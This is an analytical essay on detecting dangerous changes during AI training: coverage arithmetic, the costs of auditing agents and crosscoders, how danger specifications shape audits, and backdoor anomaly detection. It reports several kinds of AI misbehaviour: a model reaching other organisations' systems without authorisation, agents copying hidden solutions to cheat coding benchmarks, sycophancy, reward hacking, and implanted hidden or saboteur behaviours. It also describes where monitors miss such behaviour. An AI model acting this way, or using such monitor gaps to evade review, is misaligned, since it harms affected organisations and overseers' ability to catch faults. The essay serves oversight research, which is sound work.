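A review can also fail because it leaves out the relevant transcripts. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic used an agentic search to scan about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where a model might have reached the internet. The scan led to the discovery of three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but it left out a set of transcripts. The company noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, which took place in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

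People read only a small part of what these systems produce. For Mythos 5.1, experts read hundreds of transcripts, but the targeted tests alone generated tens of thousands. The whole assessment took experts many person-days. Waiting for human review can also delay training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a new classifier to monitor them. Most of the training then resumed, but some high-risk environments had to wait until people could review them.

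## How much of a training run can a fixed budget cover?

People and agents can investigate only some of the changes in a training run, so a team needs to estimate what share of the dangerous ones it will catch. To be caught, a dangerous change has to pass four stages. A signal must flag it, the ranking must place it within the review budget, the follow-up must describe it correctly, and whoever reads the description must see that it is dangerous. The expected share, or coverage, is the product

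coverage = P(flagged) × P(within budget) × P(correctly described) × P(recognised as dangerous)

where each probability applies only to the changes that passed the stages before it.

This condition matters because some changes are easy at every stage. Suppose half of the dangerous changes are conspicuous and pass each of two stages 90 percent of the time, while the other half are subtle and pass each stage 10 percent of the time. Then 41 percent of the dangerous changes pass both stages, and nearly all of those are conspicuous. Multiplying the average pass rates of the two stages, 50 percent each, would give only 25 percent. Multiplying success rates from unrelated experiments can therefore give a badly wrong answer, even if each rate is accurate.

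The last factor matters because a correct description of something dangerous may not sound dangerous. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which AI agents repair software. Some agents found the official repair in the project's saved history and copied it. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the action a routine step of an investigation. It recognised the cheating only after reading a report about the problem.

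### A worked budget

In an invented example, a training run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints, and 5 of them contain a dangerous change. The signals flag 100 intervals, including 3 of the dangerous ones. The team can follow up on only the top 40, which include 2 of those 3. A follow-up on a dangerous change succeeds 40 percent of the time, perhaps because half of the descriptions are correct and readers recognise the danger in 80 percent of those. The team can expect to catch 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the 5 dangerous changes, or 16 percent.

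| Plan | Follow-ups | Success rate | Expected catch | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 40 | 40% | 0.8 of 5 | 16% |
| Follow up every flag | 100 | 40% | 1.2 of 5 | 24% |
| Better follow-up, original budget | 40 | 80% | 1.6 of 5 | 32% |
| Both improvements | 100 | 80% | 2.4 of 5 | 48% |
| Follow up every interval | 1,000 | 40% | 2.0 of 5 | 40% |

Doubling the success rate does more than following up every flag, but it may also use more of the budget. The 60 extra follow-ups cover only one more dangerous change, which raises the expected catch by 0.4. To match that with the original 40 intervals, the team would have to raise the success rate from 40 to 60 percent. A second agent run on each interval would be enough if the two runs made independent mistakes, because at least one would succeed 64 percent of the time. That plan takes 80 runs instead of the 100 needed to follow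 up every flag, and it catches slightly more.

Agents often repeat their mistakes, though, so the second run should probably use different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some of their agents a set of ready-made audit transcripts. These agents identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, while agents without the transcripts did so in 17. When the model had a hidden concern with animal welfare, agents with the transcripts identified it less often, in 37 runs compared with 60 for agents without them.

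The choice also depends on how good the ranking is. If the ranking were no better than chance, the top 40 flags would include on average only 1.2 of the 3 flagged dangerous changes. Even perfect follow-up of those 40 would then catch no more than the present, mediocre follow-up of all 100. A team that distrusts its ranking should therefore spend extra money on more intervals, while a team that trusts it should investigate the top of the list more thoroughly.

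Neither helps with the 2 dangerous changes that no signal flagged, which limit coverage to 60 percent, however good the follow-up, unless the team looks beyond the flags. A better signal would raise that limit, but the team would catch a newly flagged change only if it also ranked within the budget. If a new signal put 4 of the 5 dangerous changes in the top 40, the team would expect to catch 1.6, the same as if it doubled its success rate. If the signal put the newly flagged changes in positions 41 to 200, the team would catch no more than before.

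### Checking the intervals that nobody flagged

A real team doesn't know how many dangerous changes its signals have missed. It can get an upper limit by choosing unflagged intervals at random and investigating them. If a share p of these intervals is dangerous and reviewers recognise every dangerous change they look at, the chance of finding none in n reviews is

(1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of the unflagged intervals is dangerous, the chance that a random sample of n intervals contains no dangerous ones is about 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So if the team reviews a random 60 of the 900 unflagged intervals and finds none dangerous, it can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 5 percent of the 900 are dangerous.

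But reviewers in the example recognise only 40 percent of the dangerous changes they investigate. Sixty reviews therefore provide as much information as 24 perfect ones, and the limit rises to 3/24, or 12.5 percent. To make this correction, the team has to know its reviewers' success rate. It could estimate the rate by mixing planted changes in with the real ones, but if planted changes are easier to recognise, the corrected limit will still be too low.

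The example has only 2 dangerous intervals, but even the 5 percent limit allows for about 45, and the 12.5 percent limit for more than 110. A random check of this size can rule out a complete failure of the signals but gives almost no information about rare misses. The team would need to review about 700 of the 900 intervals to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 2, and it might still not recognise that interval as dangerous.

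Random reviews catch few dangerous changes directly. The 60 reviews would catch about 0.05 on average, while 60 reviews of the remaining flags would catch 0.4. Random reviews are useful because the team learns about its signals from them. Finding one dangerous change among the 60 would suggest that the unflagged part of the run contains nearly 40. That estimate would be very uncertain, but it would be a good reason to stop adding follow-ups and work on the signals.

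### What signals cost

Some signals cost almost nothing. Engineers record the loss anyway, and the trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues is cheap to run after calibration.

In the main experiment, the monitor flagged 218 of 468 checkpoints. Testing the behaviour of only those would have avoided a little over half of the tests, not counting those needed for calibration. The share avoided would be larger in runs that are mostly harmless. Calibration may also have to be repeated for new models. A monitor calibrated on smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After calibration on that model's own runs, it missed 16.4 percent.

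The compute time needed to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) varies much more. According to *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), estimating it for a whole run of a small regression model takes about one hour on a TPU. Urdshals and colleagues needed 3.5 hours on an H200 for each checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B, so 1,000 checkpoints would take 3,500 hours.

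Those hours also might not produce a useful estimate. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, the usual settings for the random walk move each parameter by several times its own size and change the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer describes the area around the checkpoint. When they pulled the walk back toward the checkpoint strongly enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected the pull rather than the loss. They instead used a measurement confined to a region where the predictions stay the same, and applied it to all 144 components at 154 checkpoints.

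### What follow-up costs

The crosscoder is the follow-up with the best-documented computing time. For models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, Minder and colleagues needed 8 hours per model to collect activations, 10 to train the crosscoder, 6 to check whether its features were really exclusive to one model, and 6 to find the texts that activate each feature most. That makes 38 hours on A100 and H100 processors for a pair of checkpoints, not counting the time to read the features. Training can be quicker. Bayazit and colleagues trained a crosscoder on two checkpoints in about 6 hours on one A100, and on three in about 12.

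Agents that question the models are much cheaper. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether a customer's fine-tuning had made a model harmful. It could read the training data and question both the original and fine-tuned models. An average audit took 24 turns and several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost $120 on average.

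Prices have stayed low with a newer model. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of about $0.60 per audit with Claude Opus 4.7, largely because text the agent has already read costs a tenth of the normal price. However, these audits looked for faults in test questions, so the figure does not include the cost of running a second model.

The $1 audit was not very accurate. Egler and colleagues tested their agent on eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuned models, auditing each 20 times. When the threshold allowed false alarms in 1 percent of the audits of harmless models, the $1 version detected 20.3 percent of the harmful cases. Giving the agent more tools raised detection to 56.2 percent, their best result at that threshold, but cost more. Having a second agent review the reports of ten cheap audits and investigate further raised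 it to 50.7 percent. These rates are rough because there were only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1 percent is a single audit.

Expert time is harder to estimate. The auditor who identified Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models judged five models within two hours, or 24 minutes each. An unexplained change would probably take longer, because this auditor knew which danger to look for and had an agent's transcripts to read.

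The table applies these figures to the worked example and compares the 40 highest-ranked pairs of checkpoints with all 1,000. The costs for ten audits do not include the agent that reviews them.

| Follow-up | One pair | 40 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cheap agent audit | $1 | $40 | $1,000 |
| Ten cheap audits | $10 | $400 | $10,000 |
| Crosscoder, models with 1–2 billion parameters | 38 processor hours | about 1,500 hours | about 30,000 hours |
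| Expert judgement | 24 minutes | 16 hours | 400 hours |

Crosscoders for all 1,000 pairs need fewer than 38,000 hours because neighbouring pairs share a checkpoint, and the team has to collect its activations only once. Minder and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters needs 150 to 200 percent more compute. Crosscoders for 40 pairs would then take roughly 4,000 hours, and the LLC estimates used to select those pairs would take almost another 4,000. The total is about a tenth of the 75,000 to 90,000 hours that crosscoders for all 1,000 pairs would take at this model size. This comparison is approximate because it mixes processors and model sizes, but the saving is too large for those differences to erase.

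At $1 per audit, a company has little financial reason to limit agents to the flagged intervals. An agent with the example's 40 percent success rate would catch 2 of the 5 dangerous changes if it examined every interval. If it also raised false alarms on 1 percent of harmless intervals, an expert could check the 10 or so false reports in about four hours. On these assumptions, a company that can afford to train a large model should have agents audit every interval and use the ranking to allocate crosscoders and expert time.

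This plan's weak point is that the agent has to decide for itself what is dangerous. Egler and colleagues' agent could do this because its instructions were to look for failures to refuse harmful requests and similar problems. An agent that only described what had changed would deliver 1,000 descriptions, most of them about real but harmless changes, and someone would have to judge them all. The 1 percent rate would also be hard to maintain. At 5 percent, the agent would produce about 50 false reports for every 2 correct ones.

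### Has anyone tested the whole design?

No one appears to have published a test of the whole design on a real training run. Such a test would give reviewers a fixed number of follow-ups and compare their findings with the dangerous changes the organisers already know about. Barez and colleagues know of no complete system at scale that researchers could test in this way.

The closest substitute is Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong and colleagues that ranks the actions of AI agents for human review without anyone having to specify beforehand which actions would be bad. It summarizes what the agent did in each action and why, then places similar summaries close together on a two-dimensional map. Actions rank highly if they come from a region where one group of agents has many actions and the others have few.

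Reviewers using Hodoscope found a loophole in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. They needed less than ten minutes and read no more than 12 actions. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, stood out for how much time it spent in the project's history, where the removed code was still available to copy. After the organisers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent.

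Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer must read, on average, to reach the first clear case of cheating. In Commit0 and two other tests, it took 1, 4 and 3 actions with Hodoscope and 6, 91 and 29 in random order. Without the comparison between groups, the average rose from 4 to 62 in the second test, where cheating accounted for 1.1 percent of the actions, but hardly changed in the other two.

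This is good evidence that ranking can save reviewers a lot of work even when nobody has specified what counts as dangerous. But the measure stops at the first case, so it doesn't show what share of all problems a reviewer would find. Zhong and colleagues also warn that behaviour confined to very few runs may not form a visible cluster, and that the advantage shrinks when every group misbehaves equally often. They compared models and tasks, not checkpoints. A team could compare two checkpoints the same way, but it would detect only changes that already affect the model's behaviour.

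Other researchers have tested single stages. Kakati measured how many known declines the signals flagged in time, but nobody followed up on the flags. Nghiem and colleagues measured flagging and ranking on checkpoints with known rates of misalignment, after calibrating with labels. Ji and colleagues compared a signal with a circuit they had identified separately. They point out that such signals can be computed automatically for every component and checkpoint, while people have to work out circuits by hand for each task and checkpoint.

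Tests of how people or agents follow up a flag start with two models and omit the flag itself. Kempf and colleagues say their evaluation can judge the differences a method reports but cannot reveal real ones it misses. AuditBench does count missed behaviours, but only those implanted in finished models.

A few studies combine stages on real training runs without testing coverage. Bayazit and colleagues started from sharp changes in pretraining and looked for features that explain them, using grammar questions as a guide. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked sparse-autoencoder features through a reinforcement-learning run and found that several related to Napoleon grew stronger over time. Features for "empire" and "royal titles" rose sharply together at step 13, and keyword counts supported the result. The features both flagged and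 described the change, but the study had no list of dangerous changes, so it could not count how many were missed.

A full test would take many training runs because dangerous changes are rare. With the numbers in the worked example, a team would catch nothing in 36 percent of runs. Researchers would need about 110 dangerous changes per design to distinguish 16 percent coverage from 32 percent by the usual statistical standards. At 5 per run, that is 22 training runs for each design, with reviewers who do not know where the changes are.

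## Does the follow-up bring back a definition of danger?

A signal can flag a change without a definition of danger, but whoever investigates the change has to decide what to look for and what to report. If investigators check only for dangers they already know, they will call a change harmless when the network has acquired a dangerous habit that nobody has thought of. Ordinary safety tests at every checkpoint would have missed the same habit, so flagging the change gained nothing. It may even have done harm, because the team now has a record of an investigation that found no problem.

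This can happen even with a familiar danger. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They meant its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

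OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Testers raised a flag, but the company overrode it because its measurements looked good. Anthropic suggests that a diff tool might have flagged the new sycophancy before release. That would have helped if the tool had identified the change as sycophancy, but OpenAI might well have overridden another unexplained flag.

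### Where a specification can enter

A signal can itself contain a definition of danger, as the trait directions of Nghiem and colleagues do. If it doesn't, a definition can still enter the follow-up in at least six places. The table compares AuditBench, in which Sheshadri and colleagues tested agents on models with hidden behaviours, with the agent Google DeepMind built to compare two models.

| Where it can enter | AuditBench | Google DeepMind |
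|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Find an implanted misaligned behaviour that would matter in deployment | Find systematic, general and interesting differences |
| Starting prompts | For one tool, 106 scenarios, largely about opportunities for sabotage | 50 everyday requests written by Gemini |
| Tools | Some filter their output by subject before the agent sees it | Conversation with both models |
| Grading rubric | Does any guess match the implanted behaviour? | In tests with a known answer, does the report match the secret instruction? |
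| Choice of findings | The agent keeps ten guesses, partly by how concerning they are | Gemini picks the three most interesting |
| Behaviours used for validation | 14 behaviours chosen by the researchers | Mostly harmless habits, such as answering in French |

Some of these choices are easy to overlook. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent a list of things that do not count as hidden behaviours, including garbled text and formatting artefacts. This saves time, but in one of the 14 behaviours, the model inserts encoded messages about AI welfare into text it treats as training data. An agent that follows the list could dismiss such a message as garbled text.

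The sparse-autoencoder tool has its own filter, a language model that removes features for things like punctuation, dates and generic assistant behaviour, and keeps those for concrete subjects, goals and strategic behaviour. Without a filter, the output would be too long and noisy for the agent to use. But the agent never sees the discarded features, so it can't find out if one of them mattered.

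Validation brings back a definition of danger less directly. Sheshadri and colleagues used 6 of the 14 behaviours to develop their tools, choosing settings that revealed those behaviours well. A team that improves its agents on such a benchmark makes them better at finding the kinds of danger the benchmark's designers thought of, but the score doesn't measure how well the agents would find other kinds.

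### How ready-made transcripts narrowed the search

One AuditBench experiment shows how starting prompts can influence an investigation. The experiment used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model acts out scenarios with the audited model and another scores the conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 default scenarios three times on each model and kept the 50 transcripts with the highest combined scores for concerning and bizarre behaviour (the bizarreness score helped Bowman find saboteurs). Their investigator agent could read summaries of these transcripts, open the full versions and question the model itself.

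The agent succeeded in 30.9 percent of runs with the transcripts and 35.5 percent without them. The transcripts helped it find the habit of deferring to users but made it worse at finding the hidden concern for animal welfare. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to the default scenarios, which cover a fairly narrow range and were not meant to reveal every kind of concerning behaviour.

The agent's behavior supports this explanation. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as the default agent did. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised.

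Another model's hidden behaviour is to become much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and its transcripts described this directly. The agents read the description but took the growing enthusiasm for sycophancy and missed the hidden behaviour. The objection predicts this failure, in which an investigator has an accurate description of a behaviour but mistakes the behaviour for a more familiar problem.

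However, the overall drop of 4.6 percentage points is small, and another possible explanation is that any large amount of ready-made evidence makes an agent explore less, whatever the evidence is about. Repeating the experiment with a broader set of scenarios would help distinguish the two explanations.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied what Petri's auditor could read before it designed its scenarios. One behaviour they studied was reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Judges scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the audited model showed the behaviour. When the auditor could read transcripts of that model on a related benchmark, the average score rose in all four combinations of auditor and audited model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's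 abstract, a short description of the problem, produced most of the same increase. Giving it a real codebase as inspiration for its scenarios lowered the average in two combinations, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3.

So describing a danger to an auditor can make it much better at provoking that danger, which is a good reason to use a specification. But a low score may then reflect what the auditor had read more than how the model behaves. The effect also varied by behavior and scenario. Neither resource consistently changed the scores for sycophancy or for compliance with harmful instructions, and the transcripts did not raise reward hacking when Slater and colleagues used a different scenario.

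### Replacing "dangerous" with "interesting"

Google DeepMind's instructions do not mention danger. They tell the agent to look for differences that are systematic (consistent across answers and prompts), general (useful for predicting new answers) and interesting (novel or surprising and valuable to an AI researcher). Each description must state when the difference occurs and be neither too narrow nor too broad. The agent ran 50 times, each starting from a different request, such as how to remove a wine stain, and produced nearly 50 findings. Gemini 3.1 Pro then chose the three most interesting for each pair of models.

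Two of the top three findings for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were that the models use different algorithms to compute Fibonacci numbers quickly and that they differ in when they offer crisis helplines. The other was that Gemini 3 Pro adds emojis when asked to sound enthusiastic, even in a diary entry or a speech script. The top findings for the other two pairs included an extra line break at the end of every answer and a habit of naming the heroes of stories Elias Thorne. Only two of the nine findings across the three pairs concern how the models handle dangerous requests.

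Without a danger specification, the agent could report things that no safety test would have covered. But "interesting" is also a specification, and it favours findings that are surprising and easy to describe. Slightly less secure code for some users might seem duller than a change in emoji use. Suppose that one of 50 findings is dangerous and that interest is unrelated to danger. A list of the three most interesting findings would then omit the dangerous one 94 percent of the time. A team can avoid this by storing all 50 and judging them separately for danger.

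Leaving out the word "danger" also doesn't remove the idea. None of the 50 starting requests was for anything harmful, yet the agent went on to ask about weapons and severe violence, probably because language models learn from their training what people consider dangerous. The agent therefore still had a definition of danger, but an unwritten one that nobody could check for gaps.

In choosing Anthropic's findings, by contrast, Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for potentially concerning features. Anthropic calls the party-alignment feature the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss, but the researchers chose to compare those models because of earlier findings about censorship in a Chinese model.

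A trivial finding can point to a serious fault in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers, but the increase did not seem especially alarming at the time. A few months later, the habit had grown, and OpenAI found that answers given under a "Nerdy" personality setting made up 2.5 percent of all answers but contained two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". The reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76 percent of the datasets examined. The habit had also spread to answers given without the setting.

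The goblins were harmless, but the models had learned a habit from a reward that its designers did not intend, and the habit had spread beyond the setting where the reward applied. Both problems would matter a great deal if the habit were dangerous. An investigator who looked only for harm would have had no reason to ask where the goblins came from.

### Judging late, and judging again

One reply to the objection is that it matters when a team applies its specification. If the team describes the changes before filtering them, it can later revise its list of dangers and filter the same descriptions again.

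In Zhong and colleagues' example, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the history search as cheating only after reading about the trick. The recorded action was the same both times, and only the specification had changed. This is a single case, but it shows that a second reading can recover a finding that the first one dismissed.

A better specification helps only if the record contains the detail that turns out to matter. Zhong and colleagues group actions using summaries that leave out file and function names, so the summaries might describe honest debugging and the theft of a solution in the same words. Zhong and colleagues also keep the original actions, so a reviewer can go back to them. A team that stored only the summaries could apply a better specification and still be unable to tell the two apart.

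A correction can also come too late to be much use. By the time OpenAI traced the goblins to their source, it had already begun to train GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too. Such a delay would be serious if the habit were more harmful.

Another reply is to have different investigators describe a change and judge it. Zhong and colleagues ask the summarising model only what happened, and people decide whether it was wrong. Their reviewers reached the first clear case of cheating within about four actions on average. This is some evidence that the separation works, but the reviewers were the researchers themselves, who know a lot about how AI agents cheat, and two of the three problems were already known.

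Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, tried a similar order with AI judges on a much larger scale. Without a list of failures to look for, the judges searched for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and assessed whether the assistant had done anything misaligned to cause it. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec.

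Most of Sheahan's examples are violations, but some fit the Model Spec poorly. In one conversation, the assistant ended eight answers in a row with the same offer to continue, which is a borderline case. In another, it polished a message asking someone for a gift card, which may have helped with a scam but probably did not violate the Model Spec. Because the search did not start from the Model Spec, OpenAI can use such cases to find gaps in it.

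The judges still needed a broad idea of misalignment, and they began by assuming that bad behaviour upsets people. Such a search could easily miss a model that harms users by pleasing them. For example, people who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o generally liked it.

Adding examples to a specification can make a judge less accurate, so revisions need care. Zhong and colleagues took six examples of cheating that their tool had helped them find and added them to the instructions of four AI judges. The instructions already defined cheating broadly, as doing anything to pass the tests instead of solving the task correctly. With the examples added, the weakest judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the cheating run as more suspicious than the honest one in 68 percent of pairs, up from 62 percent. The strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 97 to 93 percent on the same measure. When its threshold was set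 to flag 5 percent of honest runs, it caught 58 percent of cheating runs, down from 86 percent.

Zhong and colleagues suspect that the examples made the stronger judge focus too narrowly on particular tricks, even though the instructions said the list was not exhaustive. A team that adds every newly discovered danger to its instructions may therefore make a capable investigator worse. To guard against this, the team can also keep an investigator that has only the general definition.

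### Several investigators and unfamiliar dangers

Using investigators with different instructions makes it less likely that one narrow idea decides the outcome. AuditBench offers some indirect support, because agents with and without the Petri transcripts did well on different behaviours. If the agents' mistakes were independent, two default agents would find the habit of deferring to users 46 percent of the time, while one default agent and one that reads the transcripts would find it 74 percent of the time. The mixed pair would do slightly worse on the concern with animal welfare, finding it 97 percent of the time instead of almost 100.

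Sheshadri and colleagues highlight these two behaviours for their contrast, so the gain would usually be smaller. Investigators built on the same language model also share its learned definition of danger, and different instructions may do little to change it.

The instructions can differ in how firmly they define the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues tell their agent that the model definitely has a misaligned behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tells its auditor that there may be no hidden behaviour, gives it no list of possibilities and asks it to describe what it finds in its own words. The discovery prompt in *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) falls between the two. It lists many kinds of harmful behaviour, such as scanning a network or claiming success without evidence, but calls them "illustrative threat lenses, not a closed taxonomy" and asks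 for similar behaviour that the list omits. A team could use all three approaches on the same flag, but nobody seems to have measured how many more unfamiliar dangers this would find.

A better test of the objection would use behaviours that the agent's designers did not know about when they built it. Sheshadri and colleagues partly did this by leaving 8 of their 14 behaviours out of tool development, but they had written the whole list themselves.

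*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) offers a way to choose harder cases by measuring how hard it is to predict what a model will learn from a dataset. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the whole dataset and predicts up to four behaviours that training on it would cause. A judge compares each prediction with what the trained model does and scores it 1 for a strong match, 0.5 for a partial one, 0.2 for a weak one and 0 for none. The dataset's surprisingness is 1 minus the highest score, so it is 0.5 if the best prediction is a partial match.

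A model trained on a very surprising dataset would be a good test for auditing agents, because they could not infer the behaviour from the data alone. But the researchers still define a target behaviour for each dataset, so a side effect outside their definitions would not count. If an outside group wrote the definitions and kept them secret from the agent's designers, the designers at least could not tune the agent to them.

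The reply about testing unfamiliar behaviours has the least encouraging evidence of all these replies. Three tools had helped agents with implanted behaviours, but when Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had implanted, the tools did not improve predictions of what caused those behaviours.

### Specifications of harm and of mechanism

Judging a change to be dangerous requires some standard of what is bad. A person can record that a model now agrees with users more often without such a standard, but needs one to object. The standard doesn't have to be written down. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off were using an unwritten one, and it covered more than the company's tests did. But an unwritten standard is harder to check, and in this case it was also easier to overrule.

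Investigators can postpone the question of which results are harmful, such as help with making weapons, by specifying the mechanism by which a network should or should not arrive at its results. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. On a trusted set of images, the predicted observations show the diamond in place because nobody has taken it. On a new input, the predictions might look the same because someone has tampered with the sensors. The proposal is to find the normal reason for the prediction and test whether it still applies, without listing every way of tampering.

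Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, turn this idea into a measurement, using the same kind of noisy random walk as the LLC. They record the loss of each altered copy of the network on a set of trusted examples and on a new input, treating the original network's answer to the new input as correct. If the network handles the new input the same way as the trusted examples, the same alterations should raise the loss on both.

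For example, suppose the loss on a trusted example is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in four copies. If the loss on a new input is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the correlation is 1, and the input looks normal. If the loss on the new input is instead 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, the correlation is zero, and the method would flag the input. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it should depend mostly on directions in parameter space that hardly affect the trusted examples.

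In language models with backdoors, the method correctly ranked at least 98 percent of pairs of normal and triggered inputs. It also worked when a model's makers had disguised its activations to avoid detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) had earlier tested simpler methods and found that their performance varied a lot between models and tasks. Both studies used deliberately implanted behaviours. Keenan and colleagues examined single inputs to a finished model, so a team would have to adapt their method to compare checkpoints.

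This kind of specification requires no list of harms, but someone has to choose the trusted examples and be confident that the network handles them properly. An abnormal mechanism can also be harmless. In preliminary tests, Keenan and colleagues could detect images that were merely unlike those the network was trained on. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the researcher Mark Xu, names the relation between such anomalies and bad behaviour as a core problem for the approach. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists a method for scoring how good an output is as a separate part of the center's plan, and treats anomaly detection as optional.

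A model can also be harmful while behaving normally by this standard. If it flatters every user, it probably flatters the users in the trusted examples too. The method would then treat the flattery as normal, and only someone who considers flattery a problem would object to it.
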